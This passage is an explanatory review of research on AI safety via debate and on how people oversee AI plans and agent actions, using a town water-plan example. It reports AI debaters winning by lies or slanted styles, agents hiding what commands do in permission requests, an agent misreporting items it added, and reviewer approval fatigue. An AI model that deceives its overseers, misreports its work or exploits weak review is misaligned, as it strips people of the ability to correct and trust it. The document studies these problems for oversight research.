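Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be *stable*. Suppose the opponent's probability for each smaller claim is off by at most *ε*. The argument is stable to degree *ρ* if, for every such set of probabilities,

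chance of a wrong conclusion ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

When *ρ* is low, small errors about the individual claims have little effect on the conclusion. When all 64 claims have to be true, an error of 1/64 on each is enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong, so *ρ* is 64. The paper's contrasting example is a claim about what most studies of a drug have found. If 40 out of 60 studies find that the drug works, 10 of those 40 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. To cast as much doubt on this conclusion, a dishonest opponent would have to be off by a quarter on each of the 40 studies, an error large enough for the planner to exploit. Here *ρ* is only 4, and it would still be 4 with 600 studies in the same proportion.

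Stability also determines how much training the systems would need. The number of debates needed before they get a useful signal grows as *ρ* to the power of the number of rounds. If a plan depends on 64 claims that must all be true, narrowing them to one by repeated halving takes six rounds with a *ρ* of 2, which gives 2⁶ = 64. For such a plan, debate is no more efficient than checking claims at random.

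Many plans are of this kind because every action needs its preconditions. A planner could make a plan more stable by adding backups. For example, if the utility kept its chlorine equipment ready, a faulty ammonia feed would cause a delay rather than leave the town without disinfectant. Whether the town should use chloramine at all may also rest on many separate pieces of evidence, as with the drug.

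If an honest planner can't find a stable argument, the method rejects its plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, since instability doesn't help a false argument succeed. The council member would, however, raise more needless objections to sound plans.

The paper also guarantees only that honesty is rewarded on average, not that the judge reaches the right verdict in every debate. It proves that a good enough opponent exists, but the procedure for constructing one requires the right answers, so developers would have to find such an opponent through training. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem by redefining stability. The paper reports no experiments.

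### Whether exposing faults pays

The second premise depends on the scoring, which takes effect through training. If the council asked two commercial chatbots to debate the water plan without training them on the scores, it could tell each to win, but neither would be penalized for agreeing with the other.

Training may not produce a good opponent. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both systems learn to be honest, forget how to point out lies because they no longer encounter any, and then one starts winning by lying again. Developers can make this less likely by having a system debate older versions of its opponent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating the opponent several times for each update to the planner, so that the planner always faces an opponent that has adapted to it.

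Irving and colleagues also want the debaters to be about equally strong, since a much stronger system might tell lies that the other can't refute. The easiest way to arrange this is to use two copies of one model, but the opponent may then overlook whatever the planner overlooked.

The scoring rewards any objection that persuades the judge, whether or not it is sound. Letting the planner reply is supposed to remove the incentive to raise false objections, but this works only if the judge can tell a good reply from a bad one.

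### Whether the judge can decide

A debate helps most when it ends on a fact anyone can look up. In one of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' examples, two systems argue about a large piece of software until they disagree only about which version of a library (a package of ready-made code) is installed. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the software.

When the last claim is technical, Irving and colleagues hope that the judge can follow its logic without knowing what all the words mean. Their example comes from an abstract branch of mathematics, but the same approach could work for the pipes:

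- The crust in old lead pipes dissolves if the water becomes less oxidising.
- Chloramine makes the water less oxidising than chlorine does.
- So switching to chloramine will dissolve the crust.

If the planner accepts the first two statements and denies the third, the council member can rule against it without knowing what "oxidising" means. If it denies the first, logic won't help her, and she needs a test or a chemist. Irving and colleagues doubt that every good argument can be reduced to steps like these, because people often reason with concepts they can't define precisely.

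If the planner starts from a false belief that the council member already holds, the opponent may be unable to change her mind in one short exchange. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, choosing people who are better at judging, or limiting debate to questions that people judge well. Debate can still correct some mistaken beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that non-experts' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

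Even a judge who could decide the last claim correctly might give too much weight to earlier statements. Suppose the planner makes a moving point about children's health and a weaker one about cost, and the opponent shows that the point about cost is misleading. Under the rules, that is enough for the opponent to win, but the judge may still side with the planner because of the point about children's health. She may also lose track of a debate of 100 statements, even if she understands each one.

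Irving and colleagues recommend clear instructions, short statements, and punishing a debater shown by its opponent to have misled the judge. Organisers can also ask the judge for her opinion after each statement. If her opinion is still changing at the end, the debate hasn't settled the question. A stable opinion is less informative, because she may have settled on the wrong answer.

### How plans differ from questions with known answers

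Researchers who test debate usually choose questions with known answers so that they can score the judges. The debaters can often quote from a text that contains the answer. But nobody can yet look up whether the switch in the water plan will release lead. Irving and colleagues point out that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin. The council member can ask for evidence that already exists, such as tests on pipes from the town, but she has to decide how well it predicts what the switch will do.

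Chance also causes problems for debates that work by narrowing the dispute. Suppose the planner forecasts that the disinfectant will last through two years of mild weather, and each month has an 80% chance of being mild. The opponent can't call any single month implausible, but if the months are independent, the chance that all 24 are mild is about 0.5%. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that halving the dispute fails in such cases, and they leave the problem unsolved. The opponent could describe an equally plausible two years with a heatwave, but a dishonest opponent could use the same tactic against a reasonable forecast.

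The council could remove some of this uncertainty by deciding in stages. For systems that act in the world, Irving and colleagues propose a separate debate for each action, because the best next action may depend on the result of the last one. The council could hold one debate before buying the ammonia feed and another before the switch, when the pipe test results would be available as evidence.

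Plans also serve conflicting goals. One plan might keep water bills low while another protects the edge of town sooner. If both debaters describe the plans accurately, narrowing the dispute won't uncover a false claim. Irving and colleagues would let a debater argue that two options are too different to compare, provided that it can defend this against the other side. But somebody still has to choose a plan, and it is up to the council member and the residents she represents to decide how much a lower bill is worth.

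In many tests of debate, one of the two answers is correct, so a judge who rejects the wrong one is left with the right one. Two competing plans, however, can both be bad. If a council member has to choose between two plans for a town's water supply and both would release lead, the town gets lead in its water whichever AI wins the debate. The council member should therefore be able to reject both plans, and the opposing AI should be able to argue for doing nothing.

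A debate also picks a winner without improving the plan. If the opponent brings up the clinic, the planner's most useful response is to admit the mistake and add a warning and new filters. Under the original rules, a debater that changes its answer halfway through loses. That makes sense in training, where the aim is to reward systems for giving the best answer first. A council that used debate to review a real plan would need a different rule that let the planner concede the point and submit a new draft.

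## How accurately non-experts judge AI arguments

A debate about the water plan protects the town only if the council member tends to side with the system that is right. Researchers have tested whether people can do this by giving them questions with known answers, rather than plans to approve. The questions usually had two options, so a random guess would be right half the time.

Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an assigned answer and the judge can question it. The assigned answer is wrong about half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score about 50%, the same as guessing.

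### Debates about a text the judge can't see

In *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long passage wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Readers who hadn't read the whole passage were no more accurate with the arguments than without them. Results were better in *Debate helps supervise unreliable experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), where the debaters, mostly people, could read a story that the judge couldn't see. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. In *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters were language models. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

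In both of the successful experiments, the debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. A marked quotation gave the judge a missing fact that a dishonest debater couldn't have invented. Parrish and colleagues had already found that extracts from the passage helped readers even though arguments didn't. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used AI models as judges and found that they were more accurate with a debate than when answering directly, if the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Without such a text, the results were mixed. Debaters arguing over whether the water plan will release lead would have no text that contains the answer.

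### Advice that is usually right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used an AI system that was right on 75% of questions, and participants knew it was right most of the time but not always. This is more realistic than a system that is wrong half the time, since few towns would buy a planner that unreliable. The deference baseline, meaning the accuracy of someone who always accepts the system's answer, was 75%.

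In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They guessed first, then questioned GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still significantly below what they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer.

But these people had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The model gave each of the 192 people one wrong answer, and 72 of them ended up with the right one, so people rejected about 38% of its wrong answers. Their overall score implies that they also rejected about 18% of its right answers. About 20% of the answers they accepted were wrong, compared with 25% if they had accepted everything.

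Not all of the 72 cases show good judgment. In 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers tested it beforehand. In another 40, people caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. A non-expert can look for contradictions without knowing the subject, but Recchia and colleagues point out that this won't work against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

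Before the conversation, half the participants also read two arguments written by a language model, one for each answer. This can substitute for debate and takes less work, because one model can write both arguments and nobody has to train an opponent. People who read the arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that wasn't significant in the planned analysis. The arguments did make people more cautious. By the end of the conversation, people who had read them had raised their odds on the model's answer about threefold on average, compared with about fivefold for the others.

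When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who hadn't (p < 0.001), and the researchers found no matching loss of accuracy when the model was right. An overseer needs this pattern, but the researchers hadn't planned the comparison in advance, so the result needs to be replicated. Telling people about a possible £6 bonus for good questioning made no significant difference.

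The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Legal, medical and Lojban experts thought that, for every wrong answer, the list included at least one point likely to help. People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, so neither group beat the 75% they could have scored by deferring to GPT-4. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

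The law students who reviewed default judgments had a file, a checklist and quotations to compare with them, while the freelancers had to find and interpret sources themselves. A council member who searched online for "chloramine lead pipes" would be in much the same position as the freelancers, although she might at least learn that the problem exists.

*Measuring progress on scalable oversight for large language models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported more encouraging results from an earlier experiment, in which people who could chat with an unreliable model answered hard questions more accurately than either the model or people on their own. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data for the factual exam questions and found that people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. People may have asked more about the questions they found harder.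 But the pattern also fits people answering for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the model said, without assessing its arguments.

Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of questions, and a model is right 70% of the time, both on the questions she knows and on those she doesn't. If she answers the ones she knows and accepts the model's answers on the rest, she would score 76% (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.70), 6 points more than the model. If the model were right 95% of the time, she would score 96%, only 1 point more. The same applies to gaps in a plan that a person can fill. The council member's knowledge of the dialysis clinic improves the plan only while the planner lacks it.

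### Judges who start with an opinion

People who already have a view may accept whatever supports it, a tendency called confirmation bias. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judgements about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong views. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream opinions about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical masks. In debate sessions, two copies of the language model GPT-4o argued about a claim for three rounds, citing reference sources, and the judge could question either copy. In consultancy sessions, one copy argued for an assigned answer. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

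| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 points. The paper's summary reports larger gains for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptical ones (4.7 points), but it is comparing accuracy after debate with accuracy after consultancy. The mainstream figure is large partly because consultancy made those judges less accurate, and the sceptical figure isn't statistically significant.

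The two groups also began with nearly the same accuracy. People's general views of the pandemic poorly predicted whether they were right about cloth masks, so the experiment provides less evidence about correcting mistaken beliefs than its choice of judges suggests.

In the consultancy sessions, a single adviser often talked people out of a correct answer. In 140 sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Judges kept the right answer in only 49% of them. Across all the consultancy sessions, judges rejected about 37% of wrong advice and 16% of right advice. These rates are close to those in the first study by Recchia and colleagues, even though the adviser in that study was right much more often. The similarity may be a coincidence, but in both experiments people rejected wrong advice more often than right advice and still accepted most of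 the wrong advice.

Debate also made people's confidence a better guide to their accuracy than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

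Carro and colleagues' test was harder in some respects. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, including nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules, and gave the debaters no reference text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three statements of up to 100 words. In one debate, the judge had to decide whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded research and then lost interest. One debater argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't yet work, and the other pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976.

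The experiments had 507 participants, but the main result comes from 92 of them, about half of whom started on the wrong side. The researchers grouped people by their answers to an initial general question, such as whether humans had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, instead of assigning them a side. If one group was larger, they randomly dropped some of its responses to even up the numbers.

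| Format and general belief | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, right belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, wrong belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, everyone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, right belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy, wrong belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy, everyone | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the final score is modest for a choice between two answers. Because the debate group began below 50%, random guessing after the debate would also have raised its average, to about 50%. The individual changes suggest that guessing doesn't explain the whole rise. After the debate, 19 people moved from the wrong answer to the right one and only 4 moved the other way, whereas guessing would have changed about half of the initially right answers to wrong ones.

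With only 92 people, the 57.6% score has a margin of error from about 47% to 67%. The experiment is good evidence that debate corrected more people than it misled, but weak evidence that judges did better than chance by the end, or better than the consultancy group, which finished 9 points lower.

In another version, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which wasn't significantly above chance. So it's unclear whether a council member who learned something from a debate about the ammonia feed would judge the rest of the plan better.

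Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73% without making them more accurate. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy after debates. In a larger group that included people from other versions of the experiment, 61% of all judgments were right, compared with 74% of those made by people who were at least 75% confident. A council could therefore treat a hesitant verdict as a reason to get outside advice.

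### Style, speaking order and persuasion

A debater that wants to win has a reason to use anything that sways the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested four ways of doing so:

- treating the opening account of the facts as the frame for everything that follows
- using more words than necessary
- using faulty reasoning, such as offering a false choice between two options
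- using technical or legal jargon

The debates concerned four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI system accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. For each story, the researchers produced a plain debate and 16 variations in which one side, sometimes the right one and sometimes the wrong one, adopted one of the styles. Each of 369 people read one debate without seeing the story, chose a side, and received a small bonus if they were right.

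The styles moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). No single style had a significant effect, although all four estimates were in the same direction. The researchers had kept only variations that swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none in the opposite direction, so the average applies only to styles already chosen for their effect. They also told the systems to use these styles and didn't test whether debaters would learn them in training.

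People sided with the first speaker in 71% of plain debates, 67% of debates where the first speaker used one of the styles, and 50% of debates where the second speaker did. Compared with plain debates, the styles seem to have helped only the second speaker, but this may be chance because only 72 people read plain debates.

The styles didn't lower accuracy overall, because they helped the correct side as often as the incorrect one. People were right in about 51% of plain debates and about the same share of debates that used the styles. The danger is in training, where a system that can win with a style whether or not it is right has less incentive to be right.

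Noticing a slanted style didn't help people identify the culprit either. About 30% of those who read a manipulated debate correctly said which side was more slanted. They chose that side less often than other readers did (48% compared with 63%), but they were no more accurate, because the slanted side was right half the time. If the planner uses a lot of jargon, the council member should ask what the words mean, but she shouldn't conclude from it that the plan is bad.

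People were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. But the correct side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the first two stories may just have been easier to judge. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by showing each debate in both orders. Speaking order matters for contesting plans because the planner normally speaks first, so any first-speaker advantage would favor the plan whether it is sound or faulty.

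The 51% in plain detective debates may not be meaningfully lower than the 57.6% that Carro and colleagues reported, because both samples are small and their margins of error overlap. Liu and colleagues didn't ask people for an opinion before they read the debate, so their experiment can't show whether reading it helped.

The detective debates were probably harder too. The researchers chose as the innocent suspect the one whom readers of the original story had most often suspected. As in the early successful experiments, the debaters knew a story that the judge couldn't see, but the judge had to infer the answer from clues, so no single quotation could settle it. In the supersonic debate, by contrast, the mention of Concorde could remind a judge of something she already partly knew. A dispute about whether chloramine will release lead is more like the detective debates, because the council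 member has no relevant knowledge to be reminded of and each side can offer its own interpretation of the same facts.

Among people who explained their choice, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. People chose this approach themselves, so the difference may reflect who chose it or which story they read. An experiment could easily test whether the approach helps by asking half of the judges to list the physical evidence before deciding.

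*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results measure influence, which can do harm or good. Khan and colleagues found that stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more whether or not they were right. In debates, making both sides more persuasive made judges more accurate, though the debaters could quote a text the judges couldn't see. A persuasive AI planner is therefore most dangerous when nobody equally persuasive argues against it.

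### What these scores would mean for plans

Suppose a judge is equally accurate on faulty plans and sound ones. If her accuracy is *a*, she objects to a share *a* of the faulty plans and 1 − *a* of the sound ones, and the difference between the two is

*a* − (1 − *a*) = 2*a* − 1

A non-expert who judges correctly 57.6% of the time would object to faulty plans only about 15 percentage points more often than to sound ones. The next table applies the accuracy after debate in five experiments to 100 plans, 10 of them faulty. It is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that these accuracy rates hold for plans.

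| Experiment | Accuracy | Faulty plans caught (of 10) | Sound plans held up (of 90) | Faulty among approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 88% | 8.8 | 10.8 | 1.5% |
| Michael and colleagues | 84% | 8.4 | 14.4 | 2.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 70.1% | 7.0 | 26.9 | 4.5% |
| Carro and colleagues | 57.6% | 5.8 | 38.2 | 7.6% |
| Liu and colleagues, plain debates | 51.4% | 5.1 | 43.7 | 9.5% |

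If 10% of plans are faulty, a judge who is right 57.6% of the time lowers that share to 7.6% among the plans she approves, but she holds up nearly seven sound plans for every faulty one she catches. A judge who is right 88% of the time holds up just over one sound plan for every faulty one she catches. Judges scored highest in experiments where debaters could quote from a text that contained the answer, so it would help a council to settle what it can from records before asking anyone to weigh arguments.

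If speaking first does help a debater, judges may catch fewer faulty plans than their average accuracy suggests. Suppose the planner always speaks first, and judges are right about 63% of sound plans and 41% of faulty ones, as in the detective debates. They would then object to 41% of faulty plans and 37% of sound ones. If 10% of all plans were faulty, 9.4% of the approved plans would be faulty too. Letting the opponent speak first in half of the debates would divide the advantage between the two sides, but it wouldn't make judges better at telling sound plans from faulty ones.

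### More than one judge

A council doesn't have to rely on one member. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

If three judges decide independently and each is right 57.6% of the time, their majority is right 61.3% of the time. If each is right only 41.3% of the time, which was the starting accuracy of the debate group in Carro and colleagues' study, the majority is right 37.1% of the time. Voting amplifies the judges' existing tendency to be right or wrong, so a panel improves accuracy only if its members are usually right about the kind of question before them.

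Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counting the votes they would have cast. The majority was right in 31 groups (43.1%) before the debate and 45 (62.5%) afterwards. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence made only two more groups right at each stage, for totals of 33 (45.8%) and 47 (65.3%), though the 65.3% was the best result for human judges in the study. The groups also included people from the deliberation experiments. In the experiment where people deliberated only with each other, individuals were already right 63% of the time after reading a debate, so voting itself may have added very little.

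A group's accuracy depended more on its members' initial beliefs than on how the researchers counted the votes. The weighted vote after the debate was right in 31 of 36 groups when most members had started with the right general belief, but in only 16 of 36 when most had started with the wrong one.

The formula also assumes that the judges' errors are independent, which is doubtful when they have all read the same debate. Suppose each judge is right on 80% of the easy half of the questions and 35.2% of the misleading half, which still averages 57.6%. A majority vote of three judges would be right on 89.6% of the easy questions but only 28.4% of the misleading ones, or 59.0% overall. As the panel grew, it would get nearly every easy question right and nearly every misleading one wrong, so its overall accuracy would fall towards 50%.

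Carro and colleagues had small groups discuss a debate for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, with almost as many people moving to the right answer as away from it. Everyone had read the same statements on an unfamiliar subject, so they may have had little new to tell one another. Discussion might help a council whose members know different things, such as a dialysis nurse and a retired plumber. In another version of the experiment, each person deliberated with two language models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which wasn't statistically significant.

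AI models can also act as judges, but the results vary by model. In Carro and colleagues' tests, reading debates raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% and lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o, playing people with the same backgrounds and beliefs as their human judges, was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the humans. Panels of identical models tended to conform. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a judge in the minority gave up a right answer in 25.8% of cases and a wrong one in 17.7%. With three different models, the pattern reversed, but the change wasn't statistically significant for panels of that size.

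Majority voting also works better for choosing between two answers than for reviewing a plan. Suppose three overseers each object to 60% of faulty plans and 20% of sound ones, and their errors are independent. If an objection needs two votes, they catch 65% of faulty plans and hold up 10% of sound ones. If one vote is enough, they catch 94% but hold up 49%. The one-vote rule would be hard to accept if every objection blocked a plan, but it may be worthwhile if an objection only leads to a quick check. For example, if only one of three council members knows about the dialysis clinic, the other two would outvote her, even though a telephone call would show that she was right.

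## How well people find faults in plans they are asked to approve

Some recent experiments have asked people to review plans, or work that an AI agent has finished, instead of answers to factual questions. Most of the tasks were software work or everyday chores such as booking a flight, so reviewers usually needed attention more than expertise. A council member reviewing a water plan would have a harder task, though she would also have more at stake.

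### Editing a plan before it runs

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave 248 people a simulated assistant built on GPT-3.5. For each of six tasks, it wrote a numbered plan and then carried it out one action at a time. Three plans were flawed and three were sound. The participants were in four groups:

- 63 people had to accept both the plan and the actions.
- 61 could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps.
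- 64 could approve, correct or replace each action as the assistant carried out the plan.
- 60 could do both.

The table shows how often each group ended up with the right result.

| Task | Original plan | Fully automatic | User edits plan | User checks actions | User does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay off a credit card | flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
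| Book a TV repair | flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Change an alarm | sound | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | sound | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | sound | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The averages don't differ significantly, but user control helped with some tasks and hurt with others. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars in two separate transactions. The plan put both into one step, but the assistant performs only one action per main step, so it always missed one of them. Splitting the step would have fixed this, and the tutorial had explained the one-action rule. Only about 14 of the 121 people who could edit the plan ended up with both transactions.

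Editing also made some good plans worse. When He and colleagues rated every plan from 1 to 5, the average rating of each of the three sound plans fell after editing. They don't report how many copies got worse, but their totals imply that at least 27 of the 363 copies of these plans (7%) lost their top rating. For the alarm task, editing significantly reduced the share of correct results.

Checking actions helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could correct the assistant got the right result 23% of the time, compared with 6% under full automation. Even 23% is low, given that anyone could have compared the itinerary with the request.

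Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The published figures imply that the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the sound ones. An overseer who objected at those rates would do no better than the deference baseline.

That comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because the flawed credit card plan usually worked anyway. The currency plan is a clearer case. It never worked without editing, yet about 84% of these participants trusted it. He et al. suspect that the plans' clear structure made them look right. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." But the experiment can't show how much of the misplaced trust came from presentation, because it had no badly presented plans for comparison and all three flawed plans were for tasks that pilot participants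 had rated as riskier.

Being able to edit the plans didn't improve people's judgment of which ones to trust. It lowered their confidence in the plans and made the work more demanding and frustrating.

### Explanations and revisions

People do better when they are given all the information they need. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, 30 people accepted or rejected plans for a robot that uses two grippers to move balls between rooms. They saw two plans from each of four planners.

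| Planner | Share of plans that were correct | Correct judgments (out of 2) | When people decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional software | 100% | 1.76 | before learning whether the plan was correct |
| Language model | 50% | 1.52 | before learning whether the plan was correct |
| Language model with explanation | 50% | 1.76 | after reading the explanation |
| Language model with revision | 50% | 1.38 | after seeing the revised plan |

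People correctly judged 76% of the basic language model's plans, half of which were faulty. The conventional software's plans were all correct, but people rejected 12% of them. If they rejected the language model's correct plans at the same rate, they caught about 64% of its faulty ones. These faults were inconsistencies, such as a robot leaving a room it wasn't in, so a careful reader could find them without knowing anything about robots.

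The improvement from 1.52 to 1.76 with explanations is statistically significant (p = 0.020), but it doesn't show that explanations help people find faults for themselves, because the explanations stated whether the plan was correct. One kind, for example, said that the plan was wrong because the robot had failed to move a certain ball. Even after reading the explanations, people judged wrongly 12% of the time.

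In the revision sessions, people chose one of two lines in the plan, and the model rewrote everything from that line onwards. Their accuracy was lower than with the basic model, but not significantly (p = 0.285). Their average trust rose from 4.12 to 4.45 on a seven-point scale, while trust in the basic model fell from 3.97 to 3.85. The researchers suggest that people may assume a revised plan no longer contains its earlier mistakes.

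That is plausible, but neither change in trust was significant, and the two groups gave their second trust ratings under different conditions. People using the basic model had just learned whether its plan was correct, and half the time it was not. People in the revision sessions had seen only a new plan. A fairer test would reveal the outcome to both groups or to neither.

### What approval rates can show

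The best data from outside the laboratory come from programming agents, which ask permission before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than commands. That may be partly right, but a plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command, and someone might reject a sound plan because they have changed their mind about what they want.

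It is impossible to judge reviewers from their approval rate without knowing how many requests are faulty. All four cases in the next table have a 97% approval rate.

| Faulty requests (of 1,000) | Faulty ones rejected | Sound ones rejected | Faulty ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 1 | 29 | 29 |
| 100 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| 100 | 3 | 27 | 97 |

The reviewers in the first row are perfect, and those in the last row might as well reject requests at random. An approval rate does set an upper limit on how many faults people catch. If *r* is the share of requests they reject, *p* the share that are faulty and *h* the share of faulty requests they reject, then

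*h* ≤ *r* / *p*

If 10% of requests were faulty, people who reject 3% of requests could catch at most 30% of the faulty ones. People who reject 39% of plans could catch every faulty plan, unless more than 39% of plans are faulty.

The 97% figure also covers only requests that reach a person. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users who have completed 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for newer users.

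Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), according to Claude's own classification of the sessions. But users also have more to interrupt when an agent runs without approval, and nobody counted the faults they missed.

To measure how many faults people catch, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a test environment and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study, but not what it measured. They rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

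Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe commands. If they rejected about 3% of them, similar to the overall rejection rate in normal use, and 10% of all commands were dangerous, then 9.0% of the commands they approved would be dangerous. At the rate seen late in long sessions, it would be 9.8%.

The company ran this study to support a product that automates the reviews. The testers also weren't protecting their own work, and professional programmers might be more careful with their own files. Still, the result makes it hard to treat a 97% approval rate as evidence that people have checked the commands.

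### Why people miss faults

A person can miss a fault because what they saw didn't reveal it, because they didn't know enough to recognise it, or because they didn't look. Each cause needs a different remedy, but most of the experiments measured only whether people missed the fault, not why.

Clear evidence shows that some AI systems hide faults from the people asked to approve their plans. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the permission request showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. One such command ran a setup script, which sounds routine, but approving it allowed any code in the script to run.

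A system's account of its own work can also be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to supervise an agent that uses a web browser. In one case, the agent reported in its log that it had added three items to a food order, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two.

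Another task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three people noticed. People needed to know that the price was a guess, but they didn't need any knowledge of aquariums.

Missing knowledge is harder to study with tasks like these, because researchers chose tasks that most people understand. The best evidence comes from experiments on factual questions, in which people who researched an AI system's answers online were no more accurate than if they had accepted them all. Some studies of agents also show that people can notice a problem without being able to explain it. In three trials reported in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), participants saw that an agent had produced an unexpected result but couldn't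 find the first step that had gone wrong. The council member could have the same difficulty if early tests found lead in the water and she had to say which part of the plan had caused it.

The decline in Anthropic's study is strong evidence that people stop checking. Fatigue or habit is a better explanation than forgetting, since testers presumably still knew what a dangerous command was after 50 requests. But the testers who reached 50 requests may have differed from the others, such as by working faster. In the study of file mishaps, 80 of the 290 reports involved users who had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. These reports include only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how risky automatic approval is.

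People may also notice something suspicious and carry on anyway. One person supervising the aquarium task saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

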